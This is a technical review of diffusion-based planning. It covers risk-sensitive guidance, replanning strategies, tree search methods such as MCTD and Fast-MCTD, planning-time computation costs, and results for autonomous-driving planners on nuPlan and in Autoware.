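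*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) gives a diffusion planner a critic that predicts the range of returns a plan might earn. Guidance then favors plans with a higher average return in the worst 10 percent of outcomes, instead of a higher overall average. The method was tested on Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that risks large random penalties for going too fast. As intended, a more cautious setting lowered the average return but improved the worst episodes. Focusing on the worst 5 percent of outcomes gave an average return of 408, and 305 in the worst tenth of episodes, while focusing on the worst 20 percent gave 452 and 271.

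The comparison included a diffusion policy but no ordinary diffusion planner, so it doesn't measure how much the new critic improved planning. The method also suits random penalties better than lucky transitions, because if a plan already has the robot safely past a hazard, the critic may predict a narrow range of good returns. A planner focused on the worst outcomes can also choose a lower average return. It would prefer a safe 0.6 to a gamble that pays 1 or 0.5 with equal chance, even though the gamble averages 0.75.

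### When to replan

Most diffusion planners deal with chance by replanning. Zhou and colleagues' method, RDM, decides when to replan by checking how likely the current plan still is. After each action, it writes the observed state into the plan, adds noise, and measures how well the diffusion model recovers the plan, much like the restoration gap. If the plan has become somewhat unlikely, RDM adds a little noise and denoises it again, which keeps the general route, but if the plan has become very unlikely, it starts again from pure noise. An agent that finds a door locked might take a short detour through the next door, then plan a new route if that one is locked too.

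On the tasks with 3 percent random actions, RDM averaged 65.2, compared with 53.4 for Decision Diffuser. With a simulated robot arm, it opened a box in 72.0 percent of trials, compared with 52.9 percent, partly because it could detect that the lid hadn't opened and try again. RDM also did better than a method that replans whenever the agent strays too far from the planned state. Distance alone may not reveal a problem such as a locked door, which can block the route while the agent is exactly where it should be. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some failures barely changed the estimated likelihood, so RDM didn't detect them.

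Jutras-Dubé, Zhang and Bera (2024), in *Adaptive Planning with Generative Models under Uncertainty*, use the inverse dynamics model instead. They train five copies, each of which predicts an action $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for its own error. The total uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \sigma_m^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_1, \dots, \mu_5).$$

The first term estimates randomness in the data, and the second measures how much the copies disagree. The agent keeps following its plan until $u$ exceeds a threshold. In most tests, this reduced the number of new plans by about 90 percent with little loss of reward, although one version reduced it by only 17 percent on one dataset.

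On one hopping dataset, the agent scored 5.3 when it followed each 100-step plan to the end and 49.9 when it replanned at every step. The simulators in these tests had no added randomness, so ordinary prediction errors were enough to ruin a long plan. The results show that agents need to replan, but they provide little evidence of how well this method handles chance.

### What replanning can't undo

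Replanning responds to bad luck after it has happened. If the agent gambles and gets 0, a new plan can't recover the 0.6 it gave up. RDM's likelihood check wouldn't prevent the gamble, because a recording of a winning gamble isn't unusual.

Replanning can even repeat the mistake at every step. Suppose a ball needs ten steps to cross a ledge, with a 5 percent chance of falling at each one. It gets across only about 60 percent of the time. A planner steered towards success generates a plan without a fall, takes one step, then generates another such plan. As long as the ball stays on the ledge, nothing triggers a different route.

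The harm is much smaller when the agent can recover. For example, an agent might have a choice between a 20-step route to the goal and a 10-step shortcut through a door that is locked half the time. If trying the locked door adds four steps to the long route, trying the door first takes either 10 or 24 steps, for an average of 17. An optimistic planner would try the door because it plans as if the door will be open, and this would be the right choice if it can replan when the door is locked.

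A planner that averaged the results of fixed action sequences could undervalue trying the door, because the sequence that goes through it fails half the time and would look worse than the sure 20-step route. The correct value also averages over whether the door is locked, but it assumes the agent can choose again once it knows. A single trajectory can't represent "go through if it is open, otherwise turn back", so the planner needs either a branching plan or a critic that accounts for later choices.

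LEAP, a related planner that isn't a diffusion model, beat the Decision Transformer in two grid worlds where turns failed 20 percent of the time (*Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization*, 2023). This is some evidence that planning several steps ahead can help when outcomes are random. But a failed turn is usually easy to correct, so the experiments don't test irreversible risks.

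### Hidden conditions that change

Some apparent luck comes from conditions that last long enough for the agent to detect them, such as a steady wind while a robot is walking. If the recordings don't include wind measurements, asking for a high return selects runs with a tailwind, and the resulting plan may fail in a headwind. Detecting the condition before acting can raise the average return substantially. In the original example, an agent that knew whether the gamble would win could take it only on those occasions and otherwise choose the safe action, averaging 0.8 instead of the 0.6 it would get by always playing safe.

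Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, represent such conditions by a hidden variable $c_t$ that changes over time and affects what happens next:

$$c_t \sim p(c_t \mid c_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c_t).$$

The variable can also affect the reward, as when the object that a robot has to fetch changes. They prove that four consecutive observations of states and actions can be enough to work out the probabilities of the hidden condition, up to a consistent relabelling. The main requirement is that different conditions have distinguishable effects. A wind that never moves the robot can't be identified, but the planner doesn't need to identify it.

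The proof concerns what the data could reveal in principle, not how accurately a network can estimate the wind from four noisy observations. One of those observations comes from the step after $c_t$, so an agent estimating the present condition has to predict that observation or wait for it.

Ada-Diffuser alternates between generating states and actions and updating its estimate of the hidden condition. It also denoises the trajectory in an autoregressive order, which limits its ability to generate all steps together. The paper reports better performance across eight environments and 23 settings. The method should help most with conditions that persist, such as a steady wind. It can't predict a new coin toss, so a planner that uses it still needs to average over the remaining randomness.

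### Opponents and other agents

Another agent's moves are also outside the planner's control. If a diffusion model generates both sides of a game, guidance towards winning can make the generated opponent play badly. A trap that works only if the opponent overlooks it then looks like a good move. The chess video model often generated such weak replies even without this guidance.

The right correction depends on the other agent. If an opponent's moves are partly random, the planner should average over the likely replies. ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer, which suggests that averaging can make a large difference. The planner should be more cautious against a skilled opponent, who will choose the most damaging reply. If an opponent could decide the outcome of the gamble, the gamble would be worth 0 instead of 0.5. Averages from recordings of weak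 players would therefore be a poor guide to playing against a strong one.

Plans can also fail around agents that aren't hostile. If two robots approach a narrow corridor from opposite ends, each might generate a plan in which the other waits. Each plan is realistic, but the robots would collide if both followed their plans. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance through Uncertainty-Based Adaptive Planning with Diffusion* (2024) presents a method for moving obstacles that estimates when a collision is becoming likely and then replans. Replanning can work while there is still room to stop or turn, but a robot that enters the corridor too fast may have no safe plan left.

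## Does more computation at planning time help, and what does it cost?

More computation helps a lot when the planner uses it to compare partial plans and abandon the bad ones, but much less when it just adds denoising steps or draws more separate plans. In OGBench's giant maze, a tree search built around a diffusion model raised the success rate from 34 to 100 percent. The first version took more than four minutes per plan, and a later one took 2.4 seconds.

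### Counting the cost

Suppose a planner generates $N$ plans for each decision, each plan needs $K$ passes through the network, each pass takes $c$ seconds, and the robot executes $m$ actions before planning again. A robot that acts ten times a second can keep up only if

$$N K c \le \frac{m}{10}.$$

If the planner generates one plan of 100 denoising steps after every action, each pass has to finish in a millisecond. Generating 50 plans one after another would leave 20 microseconds per pass. A graphics card can process many plans together, so a large $N$ need not take much longer. But the $K$ denoising steps have to run in order, because each starts from the result of the last. Guidance adds computation at every step, since a reward predictor is a second network to run and classifier-free guidance runs the main network twice.

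Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025) measured planning times on OGBench in *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*. Diffuser took 6.4 seconds to plan one route in the giant maze. Replanning every 50 actions over a 1,000-step trial requires 20 plans, which would take about 128 seconds at that rate. They measured 138 seconds. A robot taking ten actions a second would finish 50 actions in five seconds, so it would have to stop and wait for each new plan.

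### Making each plan cheaper

After one action, the best new plan is usually the old one with its first step removed. A *warm start* therefore adds a little noise to the previous plan and denoises the result, instead of starting from pure noise. Janner and colleagues tried this with Diffuser on a simulated walking task, varying the number of denoising steps per plan from 2 to 100. Using a tenth of the usual steps reduced performance only slightly. For the robot above, cutting 100 steps to 10 would allow ten milliseconds per pass, which is much more realistic.

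They tested only one task, though: walking, which suits the method because each stride resembles the last. A warm start is a poor choice when the agent needs a different route, so Zhou and colleagues' RDM restarts from pure noise in that case.

The sampler can also skip noise levels, for example by going from level 100 straight to 90, as Chi and colleagues' robot controller does. Or the plan can use a longer stride, so that a 1,000-step route needs only 200 columns at a stride of 5.

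### Why more steps and more samples soon stop helping

Extra denoising steps make the samples match the network's learned distribution more closely, but they don't change that distribution. If only one in a hundred plans drawn from the learned distribution would reach the goal, using a thousand steps won't raise that rate. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, note that in image generation the gains typically level off after a few dozen steps.

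Sampling more plans raises the chance of finding a good one, but each new plan uses nothing learned from the bad ones. Suppose a route has five junctions, and the model picks the right exit a quarter of the time at each. It would take about 1,000 complete plans, on average, to get all five right. A planner that could check each junction before moving to the next would need about 20 tries.

Ramesh and Mardani tried to use the extra computation better by searching for good noise, since some draws of the noise added at each denoising step lead to better results than others. At each step, their method runs 20 rounds, each trying four noise vectors and scoring the finished image that the network predicts from each. On average, 40 percent of the candidates are new random draws, and the rest are small changes to the best one so far. They tested the method on generating images of given objects, scored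 by how confidently a classifier recognised the object.

| | Network passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18 | 0.38 |
| Best of four images | 72 | 0.55 |
| Small changes only | 1,440 | 0.63 |
| Small changes and new random draws | 1,440 | 0.99 |
| Tree search over fixed noise candidates | 3,888 | 0.97 |

The third and fourth rows use the same amount of computation, so how the search uses it matters. But the classifier that measured success also directed the search, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the classifier's quirks. Ramesh and Mardani also didn't test plans, which, unlike pictures, have an early part that the agent can settle before the later parts.

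### A separate noise level for each time step

Diffuser keeps every column of a plan at the same noise level, so the first move and the thousandth become definite together. *Diffusion Forcing* drops this restriction. During training, each time step $t$ gets its own random noise level $k_t$, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big\lVert \epsilon_t - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},\, x_t^{k_t},\, k_t) \big\rVert^2\right],$$

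where $x_t^{k_t}$ is the noisy version of step $t$ and $z_{t-1}$ is the network's running summary of the noisy steps before it. Zero noise leaves a step fully visible and maximum noise hides it, so the training resembles masked diffusion with partly hidden symbols.

Because the network was trained on all combinations of noise levels, the user can choose the schedule after training. The table shows an example of the noise left in a four-step plan partway through generation (100 is pure noise).

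| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive generation | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole-sequence diffusion | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The last schedule determines the near future while leaving the far future uncertain. This suits planning because a little uncertainty about the next state leads to much more uncertainty about the state 50 steps later.

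The original version uses a recurrent network in which each step depends only on earlier ones, so it has no bidirectional context in the usual sense. Guidance still lets later steps affect earlier ones. A reward for the final state has a gradient with respect to every earlier step, and any step that still contains noise can change in response, whereas an autoregressive model has already fixed its first step by the time it generates the last.

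The same design allows *Monte Carlo guidance*, which samples several futures for a half-finished step and averages their gradients. This addresses plans that depend on luck, because the step no longer moves towards a single fortunate outcome. Diffusion Forcing beat Diffuser on all six D4RL maze tasks and remained competitive without this averaging. But these mazes contain no chance events, so they are a weak test of whether averaging makes plans less dependent on luck.

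A user can shorten the planning horizon to save time without retraining the model. The generated actions, unlike Diffuser's, were consistent enough with the planned states for the agent to execute them directly.

### A tree of partial plans

*Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses staggered noise levels to build a search tree. The system, MCTD, adapts Monte Carlo tree search from chess programs. It divides a 500-step route into, for example, five parts of 100 steps, and each node of the tree adds one part to a partial plan. Branching at every step, as a chess tree does at every move, would be impractical for a route that long with continuous actions.

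Each branch sets how strongly to guide the next part of the plan. Guidance pulls every state towards the goal. Strong guidance produces a path straight to the goal, which works in an open corridor but fails at a wall. With no guidance, the path wanders as the recorded agents did, which may lead around the wall. A typical set of strengths is 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and one plan can use a different strength for each part.

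Each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, follow the most promising branches to a partial plan that can still be extended.
2. **Expansion.** Choose a guidance strength and generate the next part of the route.
3. **Simulation.** Complete the rest of the route roughly, skipping most of the denoising steps, and score the result.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the score to the record of every node on the path back to the root.

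To select a branch, MCTD compares

$$v_i + W\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is the branch's estimated value, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The constant $W$, normally $\sqrt 2$, sets the bonus for neglected branches. Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times. One branch has a value of 0.6 after 15 tries and another has 0.4 after five. Their totals are about 1.23 and 1.49, so the search tries the weaker branch again in case its early results were misleading.

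MCTD stops when it finds a successful plan or after 500 rounds. It works through each plan in order by denoising the early parts faster. Later parts can still influence earlier ones while both contain noise, because its transformer lacks the usual restriction that each step can only use information from earlier steps.

### Maze results

The next table gives success rates on OGBench's "navigate" data, which contains long recordings. "Random search" samples many complete Diffuser plans with various guidance strengths and keeps the best one according to MCTD's scoring rule. It uses about as many denoising steps as MCTD.

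| Percent successful | Ball: medium | Ball: large | Ball: giant | Four-legged robot: medium | Four-legged robot: large | Four-legged robot: giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 58 | 44 | 0 | 36 | 14 | 0 |
| Diffuser, random search | 60 | 34 | 4 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Diffuser, goal fixed by inpainting | 84 | 94 | 30 | 100 | 86 | 12 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 65 | 74 | 50 | 90 | 57 | 24 |
| MCTD | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |

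The first two rows understate Diffuser's performance. Yoon and colleagues replaced its usual inpainting with the guidance towards the goal that MCTD uses, so that every method was guided similarly. With inpainting restored, Diffuser nearly matches MCTD in the large maze with the ball, without any search, but it remains far behind in the giant maze. The robot's scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three trials, which was meant to separate planning failures from failures of the controller that moves the legs.

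An ablation is more informative than comparing MCTD with random search, because those two differ in their networks as well as their searches. In the giant maze with the ball, the model succeeded 8 percent of the time with neither staggered noise nor tree search. Staggered noise alone raised this to 34 percent, tree search alone to 18 percent, and both together to 100 percent. The combination probably works because a search can evaluate the start of a route only if that start stays mostly fixed while the rest changes.

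Being able to revisit earlier choices also matters. A simpler search that kept the best candidate at each junction and never reconsidered it had no successes in the giant maze, even with 20 candidates per junction. When Yoon and colleagues kept the full tree but removed the bonus for neglected branches, success was 82 percent and planning took 25 seconds. With the bonus, success rose to 100 percent, but planning took 215 seconds.

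Success also depended heavily on the range of guidance strengths. In the giant maze, it fell to 54 percent when all the strengths were weak and to 74 percent when all were strong. A set that included some excessively high strengths still reached 100 percent, because the search could learn to avoid them.

### Getting the time down

MCTD's main weakness is its planning time. At ten actions a second, a 1,000-step plan lasts 100 seconds, but MCTD took 264 seconds to find one in the giant maze. With Fast-MCTD, Yoon and colleagues shortened the planning time in two ways.

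The first change extends up to 200 partial plans at once and updates the tree after the whole batch. Without a correction, many of these parallel searches would pick the same branch, since none has the others' results. Fast-MCTD therefore counts each selection as a visit immediately, which makes the next search more likely to pick a different branch. In the giant maze, parallel planning took about 13 seconds with this correction and 221 seconds without it. Choosing branches one at a time hardly slows the system, because selection accounts for only 0.05 percent of MCTD's running time and denoising for nearly all the rest.

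The second change is to plan with every fifth state, which shortens each part of the route and the tree as a whole.

| Ball | Large maze: success | Large maze: seconds | Giant maze: success | Giant maze: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 44% | 6.5 | 0% | 6.4 |
| MCTD | 98% | 174.6 | 100% | 264.2 |
| Parallel only | 100% | 7.0 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Sparse only | 84% | 226.1 | 100% | 18.9 |
| Fast-MCTD (both) | 80% | 4.1 | 100% | 2.4 |

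In the giant maze, Fast-MCTD is 110 times as fast as MCTD and faster than a single Diffuser plan. For the four-legged robot, planning time there fell from 214.5 to 2.5 seconds, and success fell from 94 to 90 percent. In the large maze, success dropped to 80 percent with sparse plans. Yoon and colleagues attribute this drop to thinning out the recordings, which left too few examples of some starting positions. Parallel search alone looks like the safer choice there, since it kept success at 100 percent and took only three seconds longer.

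Parallel search shortens the wait for a plan more than it reduces the total computation. The experiments ran on a server with eight powerful graphics cards, so a robot with a small onboard computer would gain less. Even a 2.4-second wait lasts as long as 24 actions for a robot that acts ten times a second. That delay is acceptable for choosing a route but too long for reacting to a slip.

*Distillation*, another common way to speed up diffusion, trains a second network to do in one step what the first does in two. Each repeat halves the number of steps again. Yoon and colleagues tried one round on their planner and got poor trajectories. The trajectories were cleaner when every part of the plan had the same noise level, so the staggered levels that the tree search relies on seem to make distillation harder.

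### Searching over whole plans

MCTD can't easily make plans longer than its training examples. When trained on recordings of about 100 steps, it never reached the goal in the giant maze, even when it replanned along the way. *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (Yoon, Cho and Ahn, 2025) addresses this with a tree in which each node is a complete short plan, joined to the end of the one before.

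This worked well in the medium and large mazes, but in the giant maze success fell to 0 percent for the ball, after about 270 seconds of planning, and 12 percent for the four-legged robot, because the number of possible combinations had grown too large. A second version finds plans between selected waypoints in advance and stores them as a graph. At planning time it only connects the start and goal to this graph and looks up the shortest route. It reached 100 percent for the ball, in 37 seconds, and 75 percent for the robot. Hassidof and colleagues' XDiffuser, which searches a graph before denoising, reached 90 percent for the robot on the same data.

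Searching over whole plans and reusing earlier ones also helps on tasks where the order of actions matters. When a robot arm had to arrange four cubes, this method succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for MCTD with replanning. Yoon and colleagues still describe real-time speed as a key challenge for diffusion planners.

XDiffuser and Mishra and colleagues' guided search, both from 2026, also combine diffusion with an explicit search. *X-DiffVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes MCTD as a way to stabilize diffusion's output, which can otherwise vary widely from the same starting conditions.

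### Search inside the denoiser

In the giant maze, adding an explicit search to the same kind of model raised the success rate from 34 to 100 percent. The paper on the chess system DiffuSearch describes denoising as implicit search, but the gain should have been small if denoising already compared routes thoroughly. Denoising lets distant steps influence one another, but a single sample soon settles on one route and cannot switch to another after reaching a dead end.

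This doesn't rule out a weaker form of search inside the network. Part of MCTD's advantage also comes from its scoring rule, which uses the position of the goal, rather than from search. A plan that reaches the goal at step $t$ of a horizon $H$ earns $(H-t)/H$, so reaching it at step 200 of 500 earns 0.6. The rule also penalises jumps too large to be physically possible. Random search used the same rule and still failed, but it used a weaker model. A cleaner test would generate independent plans with Diffusion Forcing, using the same number of passes as MCTD, and choose among them with the same rule.

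The scoring rule for the mazes doesn't include the walls. MCTD relies on the diffusion model to avoid them, so a plan that passed through a thin wall in small steps could still get a high score. For the cubes, Yoon and colleagues had to write much more into the scoring rule. A plan scores zero if it moves two cubes at once, leaves one hanging in the air, puts one where another already is, or moves a cube with another on top of it. The researchers also let the search choose which cube to move next. So some of the improvement on these tasks comes from hand-written rules that the diffusion model had not reliably learned.

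The score also depends on the rough completion of each partial plan. In the giant maze, completing plans with every tenth denoising step worked as well as using every step and took about a third of the time. Completing them in a single step cut success to 10 percent, because a promising partial plan no longer led to a recognisably good route. In the large maze, single-step completion was slower overall, at 355 seconds compared with 74, because inaccurate scores made the search explore more wrong branches.

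DiffuSearch beat a chess tree search that had exact rules but a poor network for judging positions, which is the opposite of MCTD's problem. In all the maze and cube tasks, a simple rule can recognise the goal, so MCTD can judge plans without a learned critic and stop as soon as one succeeds. A task such as making a robot run has no goal state to recognise. The search would have to rely on a learned critic and, like best-of-N selection, could choose plans that the critic overrates.

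## How well do diffusion planners work in driving and robotics?

In simulated driving, diffusion planners now score higher than most other learned planners, but a planner built from hand-written rules still matches or beats them when the surrounding traffic reacts. Much less evidence comes from real roads. In robotics, it is harder to tell whether generating the future improves a robot's actions.

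### How Diffusion Planner drives

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, which later driving papers often use as a baseline. Its inputs are the route to follow, the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 neighbouring vehicles, and a description of the nearby lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and fixed obstacles. It doesn't process camera images.

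From these it generates the next eight seconds for the car and its ten nearest neighbours, in steps of a tenth of a second:

$$x = \begin{bmatrix} x_{\text{car}}^1 & \dots & x_{\text{car}}^{80} \\ x_{\text{neighbour 1}}^1 & \dots & x_{\text{neighbour 1}}^{80} \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ x_{\text{neighbour 10}}^1 & \dots & x_{\text{neighbour 10}}^{80} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each entry is a position and a heading. The model denoises all the rows together, so the car's path can account for where the other vehicles are likely to go. The model generates no actions, because an ordinary controller can calculate the steering and acceleration needed to follow a path. With ten denoising steps, the model makes about 20 plans per second on one graphics card.

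As with Diffuser, guidance can change how the trained model drives without retraining it. Zheng and colleagues use penalties for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable movements and straying from a target speed, instead of a reward. They apply each penalty to the network's current estimate of the clean path, so they don't need to train a reward predictor. Penalties can be combined. In one example, the collision penalty alone made the car swerve off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. When the penalty for leaving the road was added, the car stayed on the road and still avoided the collision.

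The paper supports this with chosen examples, so it is unclear how often guidance prevents accidents. As written, the gradient covers the whole array, including the neighbours' rows, so guidance could remove a predicted collision by moving the other vehicle, even though the real driver might not move.

### Why a human-like path can still drive badly

An *open-loop* test gives the planner a recorded moment and compares its path with the one the human driver took. The planner's path has no effect on what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car along the planned path, and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up.

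Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree because distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of danger. A plan that puts the car half a metre behind the human's position is usually harmless, while one that puts it half a metre to the side has the same open-loop error but may hit a parked car. Small errors can also take the car into positions that human drivers were rarely in, so the model has few examples to imitate.

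Zheng and colleagues trained their planner on slightly displaced starting positions, with paths that led smoothly back to the human's route. In one ablation, removing this training lowered the planner's closed-loop score from 89.2 to 76.5. In another, giving the model the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning lowered the score to 78.7. This extra information may let a model imitate people by continuing whatever the car is already doing, which works well on recordings of good driving but badly after a mistake.

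Most of the evidence comes from nuPlan, which combines more than 1,200 hours of recorded human driving with a closed-loop simulator. In one simulator mode, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the planner's car does. In the other mode, they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead. The table shows scores out of 100 on 1,118 ordinary scenarios and 272 hard ones. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane, and PLUTO is a learned planner that doesn't use diffusion.

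| | Ordinary, recorded traffic | Ordinary, reacting traffic | Hard, recorded traffic | Hard, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's path | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| PLUTO, without rules | 88.9 | 78.1 | 70.0 | 59.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

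The first row shows most clearly why open-loop tests can mislead. A replay of the human's path has no open-loop error, yet its score drops by 13 points on ordinary scenarios when the other vehicles start to react, because the human was responding to traffic that moved differently.

The last row adds a module that shifts the planned path in various ways, scores the results and picks one. With reacting traffic, this raises the score by 10 points on ordinary scenarios and 13 on hard ones, so a good deal of the best system's performance comes from scoring and selection outside the diffusion model. Some of PDM-Closed's success may be specific to nuPlan. Zheng and colleagues also tested the planners in simulation on 200 hours of data recorded by a real delivery vehicle, a small one that uses bike lanes. Diffusion Planner scored 92.1 and PDM-Closed 81.0.

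Diffusion Planner performs worst when the car has to move far sideways, for example to change lanes. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, which is mostly driving straight ahead.

### What runs on real vehicles

Autoware is an open-source driving system that organisations around the world use on real vehicles. According to Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Diffusion Planner*, the system's diffusion planner was first released publicly in July 2025 and is set to replan ten times a second. The company TIER IV trained it on its own real and synthetic driving data. By March 2026, according to Autoware Foundation's *Diffusion Planner for Autoware (diffusion_planner)*, the model also took the delay in computing a plan as an input. According to the same page, nobody has publicly characterised its performance on other vehicles or in other conditions. Anyone can install the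 planner in a working driving system, but its documentation reports no road tests.

Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning*, tested the planner inside Autoware, connected to a simulator. They call nuPlan "pseudo-closed-loop" because it leaves out the communication delays and competition for computing time in a real vehicle. On an ordinary processor, the planner took more than 300 milliseconds per plan, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels over four metres. The typical budget is 100 milliseconds.

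Much of the delay came from the exported model encoding the scene again on each of its 11 passes, although the scene doesn't change while the model denoises one plan. Encoding it once made planning 3.2 times as fast. Yun and colleagues also found that using the previous prediction as well as the current one in each denoising step cut the error at the end of the path by 41 percent when the planner took only three steps. Their version drove successfully along a city route in the simulator.

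The main evidence from real roads concerns a different system, Hyper Diffusion Planner. In 2026, *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reported 200 kilometres of tests on a real vehicle in six kinds of urban driving, with a tenfold improvement over the base model. The tests show that a diffusion planner can run on a real car in city traffic, but 200 kilometres is too short a distance to show much about safety. A car that fails once every 67 kilometres on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of driving 200 kilometres without a failure.

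### When better candidates lead to worse driving

A planner can generate several paths, but the car can follow only one. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, measured how much quality the planner loses at this point. They copied the simulator's state, drove every candidate path for eight seconds without replanning, and scored the results. If $J(\tau_k)$ is the score of candidate $k$, the loss is

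$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k J(\tau_k) - J(\tau_{\text{chosen}})\right].$$

The best candidate is known only in hindsight, so this is a way to diagnose a planner and can't help it choose.

They then improved the generator but kept the same selector, which had learned by imitation. The average score of the best candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while the score of the chosen path fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The fall was small, but it happened in all five training runs. The average gap between the best candidate and the chosen path more than tripled, from 0.51 to 1.72.

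A new generator can offer a better best path and still lead to worse choices, because a poor selector's mistakes matter more when the candidates differ more in quality. Suppose the old generator offers two paths, scoring 90 and 89.8, and the selector picks the better one half the time. The chosen path then scores 89.9 on average. If the new generator offers paths scoring 92 and 85, and the selector is still right half the time, the average falls to 88.5 even though the best path has improved by two points.

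ExecDiffuser addresses this by training the generator and the selector on the same criteria, including staying on the road and the route, avoiding predicted collisions, making progress and driving comfortably. Training gives more weight to candidates that do well on these criteria and resemble the human's path. When the car drives, the selector first rejects paths that leave the road or lead to an imminent collision. A network then scores the rest, taking into account the scene and the previous plan. If no path passes the first check, the car performs a fixed braking manoeuvre.

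The next table compares selectors that all chose from the same generator's candidates.

| Selector | Chose the best candidate | Average loss | Score with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 56.4% | 2.50 | 83.3 |
| Fixed formula based on the criteria | 68.9% | 1.82 | 84.2 |
| ExecDiffuser | 86.6% | 0.62 | 87.1 |

Pei and colleagues also tested whether replanning could correct the poor choices. They made the car follow each selector's choice for up to four seconds, then handed control to the same full planner for the rest of an eight-second window. After four seconds on the imitation selector's path, the average score was 1.9 points lower than with ExecDiffuser's choice, and collisions occurred in 0.68 percent of cases instead of 0.26 percent. The difference in score was 0.4 points when the car was following traffic straight ahead, but 2.0 points in unprotected turns,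 where the car has to cross or join traffic that no signal is stopping.

The full system's advantage followed a similar pattern. ExecDiffuser outscored FlowDrive, a planner based on flow matching, by 1.2 points in straight following, 4.2 when merging or yielding, 4.3 in dense traffic, 4.7 when a pedestrian or vehicle cut in, and 5.3 in unprotected turns. ExecDiffuser did worst where something blocked the view. At intersections with blocked views, its safety check wrongly accepted a path in 5.1 percent of cases, compared with 2.7 percent overall.

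ExecDiffuser averaged 85.6 across six nuPlan tests, compared with 81.6 for Diffusion Planner. But PDM-Closed's published scores are higher than ExecDiffuser's in all three tests with reacting traffic, including 92.1 against 87.1 on the ordinary scenarios. All of ExecDiffuser's results come from simulation.

### Plans that flicker

A car that replans ten times a second can get a noticeably different path each time, even if the scene has hardly changed. This may cause jerky steering or hesitation. Favouring paths close to the previous plan reduces the switching but can make the car slow to react. In Pei and colleagues' tests, a fixed preference for continuity reduced switching between plans from 13.6 to 8.8 percent, but raised the delay in responding to hazards from 0.16 to 0.31 seconds. ExecDiffuser relaxes the preference when the old plan no longer suits the scene. This cut switching to 7.3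 percent, with a delay of 0.18 seconds.

*Diffusion Forcing Planner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the denoising process itself to address flicker. It divides a trajectory into the past two seconds, the present, and four future segments of two seconds each. During training, each segment gets its own noise level, as in Diffusion Forcing, but the present stays clean. The noise level on the past then controls how much the model relies on the past.

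When planning, the network runs twice at each denoising step. In one run, pure noise replaces the past. In the other, the past starts out noisy and becomes clear faster than the future. If the future's noise level is $t$, the past's is $t^2$, so when the future is at 0.5, the past is at 0.25. As in classifier-free guidance, the planner combines the two predictions, moving the one made without the past a fifth of the way towards the one made with it.

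The past therefore influences the plan only mildly, and least at the start of generation, when the model settles the path's general shape. Keeping the past free of noise throughout lowered the score from 90.3 to 89.2, apparently because the car held on to old movements for too long.

The gains were largest in steady, fast driving. The share of these scenarios in which the ride met the comfort limits rose from 60.6 to 97.0 percent, and the car's average jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, fell by 18.9 percent. However, because the network had to run twice, each plan took 130 milliseconds, too long to replan ten times a second. The share of all scenarios in which the car stayed within the drivable area also dropped, from 97.3 to 92.5 percent.

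*Temporally Decoupled Diffusion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each path into a near half and a far half, which can have different noise levels. The planner starts from 20 typical paths and does two runs. One denoises both halves as usual. The other keeps the far half almost clean, close to one of the typical paths, and generates the near half to lead into it. The planner then combines the results of the two runs.

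Li and colleagues could turn the second run on and off without retraining, which allows a fairly direct test of whether access to later steps improves earlier ones. On nuPlan's hard scenarios with recorded traffic, the second run raised the score from 76.88 to 77.95. Training with separate noise levels, together with the network changes it required, had added only 0.28 points. The second run's benefit was sensitive to how strongly the far half guided the near half. The best strength was 1.25, while 0.75 and 1.75 gave 76.04 and 74.70, both worse than no guidance. Li and colleagues compared these strengths on the same 272 scenarios, so the gain of about one point is probably somewhat optimistic.

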